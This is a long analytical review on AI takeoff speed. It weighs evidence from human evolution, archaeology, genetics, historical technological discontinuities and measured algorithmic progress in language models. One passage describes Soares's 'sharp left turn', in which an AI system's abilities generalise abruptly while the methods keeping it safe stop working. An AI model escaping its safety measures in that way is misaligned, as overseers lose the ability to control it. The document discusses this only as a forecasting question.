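Christiano also argued that the plausibility of his explanation limits how much anyone can learn from the human case. Let *s* be the probability that a gap like the one between humans and chimpanzees would arise even if intelligence has no built-in thresholds, because selection had been favouring other things. Such a gap is at most 1/*s* times as likely with thresholds as without them, so observing it can multiply the odds of thresholds by at most 1/*s*. Suppose a forecaster starts out 20% confident in thresholds (odds of 1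 to 4). If *s* is one third, the human case can raise the odds to at most 3 to 4, or 43%. If *s* is one twentieth, it can raise them to at most 20 to 4, or 83%.

Yudkowsky replied that theories which explain away an awkward fact often do not deserve a high prior probability. In other words, he thought *s* was small, though nobody has a way to measure it. He conceded that general ability should follow a somewhat different curve when developers aim for it directly. Christiano still saw about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, so the two disagreed less than the tone of their exchange suggests.

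### Why chimpanzees do not build on what they learn

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo examined Christiano's reply, focusing on cumulative culture. In cumulative culture, each generation improves on what it learned from the last, until people depend on techniques that nobody could have invented alone. Chimpanzees have traditions and some teaching, but *The origins of human cumulative culture* reports no evidence that their improvements build up beyond tools with three parts.

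Ngo pointed out that Christiano's reply depends on two claims. The first is that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had been selecting for culture all along. The second is that AI developers will keep finding whatever simple changes would make their systems much more useful. Ngo was about 50% confident in the first claim and 30% confident in the second, which gives a 15% chance that both hold if they are independent. He still moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because his estimates were rough and the argument covered a small part of what matters.

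He considered three reasons why other species might lack cumulative culture. He gave 40% to the possibility that culture is not very useful until a species' other abilities are well developed. He gave 45% to the possibility that culture would have been useful but selection on individuals could not easily favour it. Language, for example, needs both a speaker and a listener, and the speaker may lie. He gave the remaining 15% to the possibility that the necessary skills are too complex to evolve without a lot of groundwork. Only the explanation about selection on individuals clearly supports Christiano.

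Simulations by the biologists Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland give some support to the idea that culture suddenly becomes worthwhile. In these simulations, the benefits of culture rose steeply as copying became more accurate. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the skill survives for 1/(1 − *p*) generations on average, which is 10 generations at 90% accuracy and 20 at 95%.

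The effect is larger if existing techniques help people invent new ones. Suppose each generation copies a share *p* of its techniques accurately, loses the rest, and invents new ones equal to 7% of the stock it inherited. At 90% accuracy, the stock shrinks by 3% per generation, and less than 5% of it remains after 100 generations. At 95%, it grows by 2% per generation and is seven times as large after 100 generations. In this example, the stock grows only if accuracy is above 93%. A species could cross that threshold through slow improvements in memory, attention or tolerance of others, so culture could take off without any sudden change in the brain.

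Real skills vary in difficulty, however. Catching a fish is easier to copy than building a house. A population might cross the threshold for one skill after another, in which case the number of skills it could maintain would rise more gradually.

Ngo also doubted that AI developers are much better than evolution at noticing what they are missing. He gave the example of neural networks, which most of the field dismissed after the 1969 book *Perceptrons* criticized them. He suspected that, before anyone had seen an animal with culture, nobody would have predicted how much chimpanzees could gain from it.

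### Does cultural transmission explain the human case?

In 2022 Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predicted a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities abruptly generalise to many new domains while the methods that had kept it safe stop working. Like Yudkowsky, he cited human evolution as a precedent.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope replied that the precedent had a cause with no close counterpart in AI. He argued that animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly all they learned is lost when they die, and only a slight change in the species' genes carries over. Human culture lets part of that learning survive.

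Pope roughly estimated how much difference this makes. If a brain updates itself twice per second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. The calculation assumes that a brain update and a generation of selection are equally informative, which Pope considers conservative, and the share that culture preserves is also an assumption. But it shows how human abilities could have grown very rapidly without any sudden improvement in individual brains.

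In Pope's view, AI developers have no comparable unused resource, because they put most of their compute into one large training run. To repeat evolution's situation, they would have to train a system for a billion steps, delete it, make one small change to its design and start again. Pope accepted that a fast takeoff could still happen for other reasons, such as AI systems speeding up AI research, but he thought human evolution was no evidence for it.

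Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, objected that Pope's account of other animals was wrong. Young animals learn from their parents, and beavers inherit dams. In some areas of a monkey's brain, about 10% of neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it watches another perform it, which could support a lot of imitation. If simply passing on more information had been so valuable, many lineages should already have done so. Kulveit concluded that something else must have changed in humans, but that nobody knows what. It might have been fire, symbolic language, better cooperation or the start of cultural evolution as a process of its own.

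He illustrated this with an imaginary world in which anyone who repeats one particular string of 128 bits gains a 50% fitness advantage. Apes there might have been able to pass on far more than 128 bits for millions of years and lacked only the right string. Discovering it would then have caused a sudden change. He argued that as long as researchers cannot tell whether human history was more like this world or more like Pope's account, they cannot rule out that it supports a discontinuity.

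Part of Pope's argument still holds despite this objection if it is about accumulating knowledge instead of transmitting it. Animals do pass on what they learn, but each generation seems to pass on about as much as it received. However, this describes what happened without explaining why accumulation started in hominins, which a forecaster would need to know. Kulveit also disputed that AI developers have left little unused. GPT-4, a leading model at the time, did not retain what a user taught it from one conversation to the next.

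### Did modern behaviour begin suddenly?

If one small change made humans what they are, many new abilities should appear together in the archaeological record, ideally alongside a change in the brain. Archaeologists once thought they had found this pattern. According to the "human revolution" model, modern behaviour arose 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, at nearly the same time across Africa, Europe and Asia. Its supporters linked the change to an advance in cognition, a possible reorganisation of the brain and the origin of language. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Revisiting the Dawn of Human Cognition* notes that influential books by Jared Diamond and Yuval Noah Harari spread similar accounts.

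McBrearty and Brooks (2000) argued in *The revolution that wasn't* that the apparent revolution came from focusing too much on Europe. Blades, bone tools, processed pigments, fishing and long-distance exchange had all appeared in Africa tens of thousands of years earlier, at sites far apart in space and time. They seemed to emerge together in Europe because modern humans brought them there together. As with the wrasses' throat jaws, researchers got the date wrong, in this case because they mistook a migration for an invention.

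Defenders of a revolution could accept that modern behaviour began in Africa and still think it began abruptly. A handout on MIT OpenCourseWare quotes one proponent of this view, who holds that fully modern behaviour appeared in Africa roughly 50,000 years ago. He or she would accept earlier art only if large numbers of patterned objects were found in sealed, deeply layered deposits. This strict standard guards against false claims, but it also makes a gradual beginning look sudden, because the first examples of any practice tend to be few.

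In *The revolution that still isn't*, Scerri and Will (2023) tested three accounts against the African evidence and rejected them all: that modern traits appeared as a single package, that they emerged gradually across the whole continent, and that they were directly linked to changes in the brain. Innovations appeared at different times in different regions, and many did not last. Scerri and Will think population size and contact between populations explain much of this pattern. A group could therefore gain or lose complex techniques without any change in its members' brains.

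There is still some evidence for a late change, however. *The Minimalist Program and the Origin of Language* contrasts earlier innovations, each followed by hundreds of thousands of years of little change, with a steady series of innovations that began about 100,000 years ago. These included pierced shells and mixed pigments, then engraved plaques and fire-hardened materials. Modern humans spread out of Africa about 70,000 years ago, and their last hominin rivals had disappeared by about 40,000 years ago. The paper places the shift to steady innovation 100,000 years after the first anatomically modern people, so modern anatomy may have been necessary for the shift but did not cause it alone.

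It is also unclear how much of the new behaviour was unique to modern humans. American Scientist's *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins* lists pigments, perforated beads and burials associated with Neanderthals. *Expanding the causal menu* nevertheless finds enough agreement among archaeologists that the two groups differed in technology and use of symbols, even if they dispute the details.

### The gene that seemed to explain language

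For some years, the best candidate for a small genetic change with a large effect was *FOXP2*. In 2001 geneticists traced severe speech difficulties in a British family to a mutation in this gene. The human and chimpanzee versions of its protein differ at only two positions. In 2002 Wolfgang Enard and colleagues reported that the human gene showed signs of a selective sweep within the last 200,000 years. *The role of contactin-associated protein-like 2 in neurodevelopmental disease* explains that in a sweep, a beneficial variant spreads so quickly that the DNA next to it spreads too, which reduces genetic diversity in that region. The date fit the idea that language had set off modern behaviour.

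Later studies weakened the evidence. In 2007 researchers found both changes in Neanderthals, which suggests that the changes are older than the split between Neanderthals and modern humans. *FOXP2* reports that one of the two also evolved separately in some carnivores and bats, while whales, which learn their calls, have neither. In 2018 Elizabeth Atkinson and colleagues searched hundreds of genomes from around the world and found no evidence of recent selection on the gene. They concluded that the earlier signal came from the mix of people in the original, much smaller sample.

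*FOXP2* probably still matters for language. *The evolutionary history of genes involved in spoken and written language* reports that giving mice the two human changes to the gene altered their learning and brain cells. It also suggests that spoken language depends on many genetic changes, each with a subtle effect. Some of these changes could be recent. One variant that affects how *FOXP2* is regulated is nearly universal in humans but absent in Neanderthals, and a different gene, *CNTNAP2*, shows signs of selective sweeps that began after humans and Neanderthals split. A recent genetic threshold therefore remains possible, but the evidence on *FOXP2* removes the only well-known single-gene candidate for it.

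*Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population* (2025) uses population history to date the capacity for language to at least 135,000 years ago. All living peoples have language, and genetic evidence suggests that their ancestors had begun to separate by then, so the capacity was probably already present. This method cannot show how much earlier it arose, or whether it arose quickly.

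### When tools became too complex to reinvent

Stone tools survive for millions of years, so they record cumulative culture over a longer period than beads or pigments do. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, counted the steps needed to make tools from different periods. To see how complex a tool can be without knowledge built up over generations, they compared these with tools made by other primates, by inexperienced people and by striking stones at random. *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (ASU News, 2024) gives the ranges of step counts.

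| Period | Steps needed to make a tool |
|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 1 to 6, within the comparison range |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4 to 7, slightly above it at the top |
| After 600,000 years ago | 5 to 18 |

The maximum rose by one step between the first two periods and by eleven in the last. At roughly the earlier pace, eleven steps would have taken more than ten million years. This is good evidence that progress sped up, although the maximum may also have risen because there are more kinds of tools to count from later periods. But the last period covers 600,000 years, or about 24,000 generations, so the ranges cannot show that the maximum jumped suddenly at the start of it. The period also began too early for a threshold unique to *Homo sapiens*, and possibly before the split from Neanderthals.

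Hominins had been making simpler tools for a very long time before that. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) found no gap in the African Oldowan record long enough to suggest that hominins lost the knowledge and had to rediscover it. If toolmakers did pass on their methods throughout that time, transmission alone was not enough to start accumulation, which supports Kulveit. However, beginners can match the complexity of these early tools, so the record would look much the same if hominins had often reinvented them.

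Colagè and d'Errico (2025), in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, judged the simplest kind of teaching or learning that could have sustained each of 103 cultural traits, from hand-axes and hafted tools to burials. They conclude that hominins could explain things to each other, perhaps with gestures and words, by at least 600,000 years ago, and that the period from 200,000 to 100,000 years ago was a turning point for modern language. These conclusions depend on the judgement of the two researchers and the specialists they consulted, whose advice led them to change about 12% of their initial assessments. The results suggest at least two important periods, several hundred thousand years apart.

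The biological changes were spread out as well. According to Key's 2026 review, the hands, teeth, gut, shoulders and brain of hominins changed at different times over more than two million years, often alongside new tools. For instance, cutting up food before eating it allowed hominins to manage with smaller teeth and jaws, and those with smaller teeth then depended more on tools. A hand bone from 1.42 million years ago has a small projection that stabilises the hand when it grips heavy objects, but large hand-axes are older, from about 1.75 million years ago. There are too few fossils to tell whether the projection made such tools possible or their use favoured it. Key presents several of these feedback loops as conjecture. If even some of them are right, human intelligence resembles the confluence that Donoghue and Sanderson proposed for plants much more than a single innovation.

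### A case seen only by its winners

Human intelligence has the same single-origin problem as milk or feathers. It also has a problem they don't, because the people who study it would not exist if it had not evolved. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter worked out how this affects what researchers can learn from the history of intelligence.

Carter supposed that intelligent life requires several hard steps, each of which would usually take much longer than a planet remains habitable. On most planets, time runs out and nobody is there to notice. If a planet stays habitable for a time *T*, and *n* hard steps occur at average rates λ₁ to λₙ, the probability that all of them happen in order is approximately

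*P* = λ₁λ₂…λₙ*T*ⁿ/*n*!

The rates determine how many planets succeed, but have almost no effect on when the steps occur on the planets that do. On those planets, the steps are evenly spaced on average, with *T*/(*n* + 1) between consecutive steps and the same amount of time left at the end.

For example, suppose a planet remains habitable for 5 billion years and intelligent life requires a single hard step. If the step takes 100 billion years on average, about 5% of such planets will produce intelligent life. If it takes 100 trillion, about 0.005% will. In both cases, on the planets where intelligent life appears, it does so after about 2.5 billion years on average. Its date of arrival therefore can't tell the inhabitants whether the chance of intelligent life was 5% or 0.005%.

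Observer selection weakens one part of Yudkowsky's argument. Human brains prove that such intelligence is possible, but evolution's having found it is poor evidence that it is easy to find. The last step might have needed a rare combination of mutations or circumstances, and the species that took it would still look back and see that evolution had succeeded. Observer selection is less relevant to whether the change was abrupt, since a species that became intelligent slowly could make the same observation.

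In 2025 the geobiologist Daniel Mills and colleagues questioned whether there were any hard steps. An evolutionary event may look unique because other lineages that went through it died out without leaving a trace, or because the first lineage to succeed prevented others from following. The timing of these events may also reflect conditions on Earth. For example, large animals need oxygen, and the atmosphere had too little of it for most of the planet's history. On this account, humans didn't need extraordinary luck to evolve and appeared roughly when Earth became suitable for them. This is hard to distinguish from Carter's model with evidence from only one planet.

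The gap between humans and chimpanzees looks so wide today partly because the species in between have died out, much as the loss of the dinosaurs widens the gap between birds and crocodiles. Several hominin species lived at the same time for much of the past two million years, and some had hand-axes or fire. This complicates Yudkowsky's remark that human intelligence did not arrive through a range of intelligent species competing for the same niche.

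The economist Robin Hanson has tried to avoid relying on a single case by treating the arrival of humans as one of four transitions. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* lists the others as the first animal brains about 600 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. Hanson treats each as a shift to faster growth. Four cases are better than one, but he chose them knowing how they turned out, and animal brains and industry have little in common besides the faster growth that followed them.

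### Which parts of the arguments survive

Yudkowsky is right that a brain shaped by one way of life can later support very different ones. People built nuclear plants without first evolving new brains. But this also undermines his use of human impact as evidence of a sudden jump in the brain. Humans 50,000 years ago had brains much like ours but far less than 10% of our impact. Only a few million people were alive before farming began, compared with more than 8 billion today. Most of today's impact came from knowledge, institutions and population growth that took thousands of generations to build up.

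Christiano's point about selection is a good reason not to assume that AI progress will follow the curve of human evolution, but it does not establish that AI will improve smoothly. As Ngo pointed out, developers often train systems on tasks that are easy to measure and hope that broader abilities will follow. An important ability could therefore still appear as a side effect, which is how Christiano explains the rapid change in humans.

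The archaeological evidence fits Pope's emphasis on culture better than it fits a single mutation, but he goes too far in concluding that the human case has no bearing on AI. That would follow only if researchers knew why culture began to accumulate and could show that nothing similar applies to machines. In the copying example above, a small gain in accuracy turned a shrinking stock of knowledge into a growing one. Whether AI systems could cross such a threshold depends on how reliably they pass on what they learn and how much they add to it. Researchers can measure both without first resolving how human intelligence evolved.

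## How often has technology jumped ahead of its trend?

The rise of humans is a single case, but the history of technology offers many, some with centuries of measurements. Between 2015 and 2021, AI Impacts searched this history for discontinuities to learn how likely one is in AI. It found ten events that each clearly brought more than a century of progress at once. Such large jumps seem to be uncommon, and many famous inventions did not cause one.

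### Turning a jump into years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how the researchers gathered about ninety suggested cases by asking online, offering a bounty and searching for graphs that rose abruptly. They then looked for metrics with enough historical data, such as the pounds of cotton one worker could clean in a day. For each new record, they measured how many years ahead of the earlier trend it was.

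Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance below a certain temperature, make a simple example. The highest such temperature on record rose from 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) in 1911 to 35 in 1986. A year later, a new ceramic reached 93. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* treats the earlier progress as a straight line:

(35 − 4.2)/75 ≈ 0.41 kelvin per year

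(93 − 35)/0.41 ≈ 141 years

One year had passed between the two records, so the discontinuity is 140 years. But the result depends on the assumed shape of the trend. If the record had instead been growing by a constant percentage, about 2.9% a year, the same jump would be less than 35 years ahead of the trend and would not count as large. The researchers used their judgement to choose between straight lines and exponential curves.

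After the jump, the record rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, so progress also accelerated. Jumps and accelerations often occur together. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. If the pattern is real, a jump suggests that more fast progress will follow. But the method may explain part of the pattern. The researchers usually kept comparing new records with the old rate until the third point of a faster trend, so the start of an acceleration can register as a jump.

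Measuring in years also makes small gains look large when earlier progress was very slow. In 1569, Beauvais Cathedral became the tallest structure then standing by about two metres, which the formula converts into 138 years. The researchers therefore called a discontinuity robust only if they judged that it clearly departed from a well-established trend. Beauvais and the Eiffel Tower both failed this test. The formula put the Eiffel Tower more than 9,000 years ahead because height records had barely moved in the centuries before it.

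Measuring discontinuities in years of progress at the previous rate makes large gains look small in fast-moving fields. If performance doubles every year, a ten-year discontinuity requires a thousandfold gain, and a hundred-year one requires a factor of about 10³⁰. A lack of large discontinuities is therefore much weaker evidence of smooth progress in computing than in bridge-building.

### Ten large jumps

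AI Impacts examined 37 or 38 trends, depending on which of its counts is used. Besides the ten large, robust events, Grace lists five robust jumps of ten to a hundred years and 48 others that were smaller or departed from a less certain trend.

| Event | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
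| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | 132 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | About 500 |
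| Ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Operating temperature | 140 |

Grace expected many small errors in the data but would have been surprised if the list gained or lost more than three entries. The choice of curve affects the list more. For example, the *Great Eastern* goes from about 400 years ahead of trend to 11 or 13 if ship sizes were following the hyperbola that fits the Royal Navy's largest warships.

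Some of these jumps had little practical effect. In Erwin's terms, they were novelties that did not become innovations. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it apparently never filled its cargo holds, and its owners sold it after years of losses. The Paris Gun fired small shells and was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city.

### Nuclear weapons and penicillin

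Nuclear weapons are the best-known large jump. Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT would do the same work as one kilogram of it. Early gunpowder rates about 0.5, and the strongest explosive of the early 1940s rated just under 2, which implies a doubling roughly every 600 years. The atomic bomb Fat Man rated about 4,500, more than eleven doublings higher. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* therefore estimates the jump as about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, and other reasonable ways of drawing the trend give more than 3,000.

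Yudkowsky and others have used nuclear physics as an analogy for sudden progress in AI, but Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that they mean a threshold within one device, not the jump in the historical record. As physicists add fissile material to a nuclear pile, it stays almost inert until a chain reaction can sustain itself, then quickly becomes extremely reactive. The historical jump seems to have come mainly from nuclear reactions releasing far more energy than chemical ones.

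The jump also disappears if the measure is cost. AI Impacts estimates that making an atomic bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, in 2014 dollars, or $111,000 with the cost of the Manhattan Project included. TNT itself cost about $10,500 a ton. The comparison is rough, since the TNT figure leaves out the cost of a conventional bomb's other parts, but it shows no clear improvement. The savings came later, and *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that by 1950 atomic bombs cost about a tenth as much as firebombing for the same number of deaths.

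AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) found no discontinuity of more than ten years in US syphilis deaths, even though penicillin is famous for transforming medicine and syphilis was one of its main uses. The largest departure from the trend was a drop around 1940 worth five years of progress. Penicillin cannot have caused that drop, because in June 1942 there was still only enough American penicillin to treat ten patients. A national campaign against syphilis had begun in 1938, but AI Impacts was not sure that it explained the timing.

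The older treatment, a combination of arsenic and bismuth, reportedly cured more than 90% of patients who completed it, and an early figure for penicillin was 85%. But the older treatment took about a year and could be dangerously toxic, and perhaps only a quarter of patients received a full dose. If the figures are comparable, it cured about 23 of every 100 patients who started it. Penicillin took about eight days, and nearly everyone could finish. Penicillin would therefore have a large advantage in cures per patient who started treatment, but none in cures per patient who finished.

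Even so, penicillin may not have been far ahead of its trend. Arsenic-based drugs had replaced mercury for syphilis only a few decades earlier, and doctors had called the first of them a "magic bullet". But the syphilis study doesn't rule out a jump in the treatment of other infections, such as infected wounds.

Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, reports that rapid earlier progress often shrank or removed the jump he had expected from a famous invention. The laser, for instance, followed an intense explosive flash lamp from the 1940s. Two other industrial methods of making nitrogen compounds preceded the Haber process, which often gets much of the credit for feeding a growing population. People forget the precursors of the version that spread, much as biologists credited the bird's wing with changes that began long before birds. Nuclear weapons,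 however, were a real jump, so an invention's fame is still weak evidence of one.

### How the choice of metric creates or hides a jump

The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. A ship took more than a week, so the cable put the speed of sending a short message 2,085 years ahead of its previous trend. But a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words, so whether the cable counts as a discontinuity depends on the length of the message.

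Some metrics don't reflect a technology's progress until it meets a minimum standard. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane flew at about 30 miles per hour, a speed that the fastest ocean liners averaged in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But aeroplanes improved for 16 years before one could fly that far, and none of that improvement showed in the record for transatlantic speed. The record then jumped, because the first aeroplane to cross was about four times as fast as the best liner.

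Missiles produced a similar jump. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it needs a very high speed to cross an ocean, about 7,000 knots for the shortest Atlantic route. Grace observes that anyone who tracked the speed of rockets could have predicted that the speed record for delivering weapons would leap once rockets had enough range. Forecasters can therefore sometimes predict a discontinuity by measuring its components separately.

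Jumps were also more common in features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in measures closer to its purpose. The 16 product features in the sample averaged 4.6 discontinuities of at least ten years, while the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* describes as plausible the explanation that people search hardest for improvements in what they care about most, and usually find many small ones. The evidence for this is limited because the sample included only three trends in overall value, which were especially hard to measure.

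*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, draws on the same investigation to argue that large jumps are rare in fields where people work hard to improve the metric. According to the paper, research in such fields divides into many streams, so a jump in one has little effect on the total. If twenty streams contribute equally to a year's progress and one suddenly contributes twice as much, the total rises by only 5%. But the argument holds only if progress in one stream can substitute for progress in another. Additional speed could not make up for an aeroplane's lack of range, so the benefits of all the earlier work appeared only once the last problem was solved. The argument also concerns jumps relative to inputs such as compute and research effort, so a sudden increase in spending could still produce a jump relative to calendar time.

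### Why the count is not a base rate

About 32% of the trends contained at least one large, robust discontinuity, but the share among all technologies may be lower. AI Impacts included most of the trends because somebody suspected a jump, which is similar to the biologists' problem of picking only winners. It calls the figure "something like an upper bound", though the true share could be higher, since for some trends the researchers had data from only a short period and could have missed jumps outside it.

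On average, a trend had one large, robust discontinuity per thousand years, but these jumps accounted for about 14% of all the progress measured.

In 2020 the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to estimate a base rate for discontinuities. He took 50 technologies from a list on Wikipedia, whose editors had presumably not been looking for discontinuities. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, which is 24% of the list. He guessed that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which leaves four large, robust cases, or 8% of the list.

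This sample is better, but the measurements are worse. Sempere mostly read encyclopedia entries and used his own judgement, and he acknowledged that his interest in discontinuities might lead him to see too many. For example, he counted the transistor as a big jump, but a critic replied that computation per dollar had kept growing at almost the same rate when the most important type of transistor appeared. A list of notable technologies also over-represents successes. Its entries range from condoms to all of robotics, and a broader field has more chances to contain a jump.

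Sempere's guess of one third is uncertain too. An AI Impacts researcher noted that the two projects had eight technologies in common, and that AI Impacts had found large, robust discontinuities in three of them. That is close to Sempere's guess, but with so few cases the true share could be anywhere from about 9% to 76%.

Forecasters of takeoff also need the chance of a jump at a particular time, which is much lower than the chance of one at some point in a technology's history. Sempere adjusted his estimate for AI upwards, to a 30% chance that it is a technology with a large, robust discontinuity, and a 2% chance per year if so. Over any given ten years, that comes to

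0.30 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰) ≈ 5.5%

He described the adjustment as unprincipled and added that such estimates might apply only while humans do the research.

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) began with a dataset of costs for 53 technologies instead of with suspected jumps. It modelled the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, in which cost falls by a steady percentage on average but chance pushes it above or below that path. The model described the spread of forecast errors well across many technologies. Forecasts were therefore regularly wrong, but the typical size of their errors could be estimated. This result covers only costs, however, and even nuclear weapons showed no clear jump in cost.

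### Steps without surprises

Recent research has found uneven progress in much larger datasets. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) tracks successive records in nine domains, including 10,439 algorithms on 385 AI tasks and nearly 5.8 million entries to data science competitions. It attributes the unevenness to an interplay between "radical resets and incremental refinements". Competition archives include obscure entries as well as famous ones, so they avoid much of the selection bias in AI Impacts' sample. But a leap on one competition task is much smaller than a century of progress in a whole technology.

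*Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) takes the term "punctuated equilibrium" from palaeontology, where it describes species that change little for long periods and then comparatively fast. It cites a 2005 study by Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis, who found that 14 technologies tended to improve in steps, with little progress in between.

Steps like these aren't necessarily discontinuities in AI Impacts' sense. Suppose a technology makes no progress for nine years, gains ten units in the tenth, and then repeats the pattern. Its long-run rate is one unit a year, so each step brings ten years of progress after a ten-year wait, and the discontinuity is zero. Anyone who knew about the earlier steps would have expected the latest one, even if it looked like a breakthrough on its own.

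## How much of AI's past progress came from single breakthroughs?

Much of the measured gain in language models' efficiency seems to come from one invention, the Transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. But most of that gain appeared only as developers used far more compute, and the estimate of its size is an extrapolation from very small models.

### Measuring a method in compute

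Researchers compare methods by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method reduces the compute needed to reach the same performance. If an old method needs 700 units of compute to reach a certain score and a new one needs 100, the gain is 7.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated the combined gain from all improvements in the first stage of training. It fitted a formula to results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. In the formula, prediction error falls as models grow and train on more data, and better methods have the same effect as enlarging both the model and its data by a constant percentage each year. In the paper's preferred version, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. Extending the estimates over 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000-fold, while the compute developers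 used grew about a millionfold.

Ho and colleagues called this extrapolation naive, and no pair of models in their data showed even a 10,000-fold gain. The halving time is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over nine years, the slow end would give a gain of less than 200-fold and the fast end a gain by a factor of nearly 17 million.

### Removing one component at a time

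In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which innovations produced the 22,000-fold gain, which they date to 2012–2023. They ran ablations on a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replacing one component at a time with an older version and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same prediction error.

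| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer | Rescaling them after each layer | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a method for adjusting parameters | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a function inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17 |
| A simpler formula for rescaling signals | The standard formula | 1.09 |
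| Newer schedules for the size of training steps | Older schedules | Less than 1.05 |

If the gains were independent, the total gain would be the product of the separate estimates, which is 21.7 including the move to the Transformer itself. Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of only 7.9 when they compared the complete modern Transformer with an LSTM, the leading design for language before 2017. They found a similar discrepancy within Transformers, where reverting four components together removed a gain of 1.33, although the separate estimates multiply to 3.55.

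They explain this by comparing a modern car to a Ford Model T. A modern car with a Model T's engine might run worse than the Model T ever did, because the other parts don't fit the old engine. An ablation measures how much a finished system depends on a component, which can be far more than the component added when it was invented.

Gundlach and colleagues took estimates for several other improvements from earlier research rather than testing them. These were a factor of about 2 for mixture-of-experts models (which run only part of the network for each word), 3 for better training data, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into units. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives about 76, which still leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

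### Gains that grow with compute

The missing factor could come from innovations that help large models more than small ones. Such an innovation has no single compute-equivalent gain, so researchers have to give the gain as a function of compute.

The move from LSTMs to Transformers appears to work this way. An LSTM, a design from 1997, reads text in order and carries forward a memory of fixed size. A Transformer can refer back to any earlier word directly through its attention heads, and during training it can process a whole passage at once. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes. They assumed that 1.9 units of prediction error come from the unpredictability of text itself, and fitted a curve to how the rest falls with compute, *C*:

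Transformer: error − 1.9 = 86.2 × *C*^(−0.093)

LSTM: error − 1.9 = 39.7 × *C*^(−0.067)

The small difference between the exponents has a large effect on the compute needed. Halving the avoidable error takes about 1,700 times as much compute with a Transformer (2^(1/0.093)) and about 31,000 times as much with an LSTM (2^(1/0.067)), so each halving multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 18. In the experiments, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at an avoidable error of 3.4 and 29 times as efficient at 2.5. The curves imply an advantage of about 77 times for the amounts of compute in use in 2017.

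They also found that gains from a better split between model size and training data depend on scale. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most additional compute for larger models. With ten times the compute, their rule gives a model about 5.4 times as large, trained on 1.9 times as much data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained the Chinchilla model, found that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2 in this case. Part of this progress therefore came from correcting a recent mistake. The benefit appears mainly in large models because Kaplan's rule came from small experiments and did little harm at that size.

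The trend in compute among notable models had reached about 1.3 × 10²² operations by 2023. At that level, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a gain of 352 from replacing LSTMs with Transformers that follow Kaplan's rule. The better split adds a factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted adds about 2.6, for a total of roughly 3,360. Because these factors multiply, the researchers compare their logarithms, which add. The two scale-dependent changes account for

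ln(352 × 3.7)/ln(3,360) ≈ 88%

of the total, and the Transformer alone accounts for 72%. The remaining gap between 3,360 and 22,000 is a factor of 6.5, which might come from better data, many small innovations or errors in either estimate.

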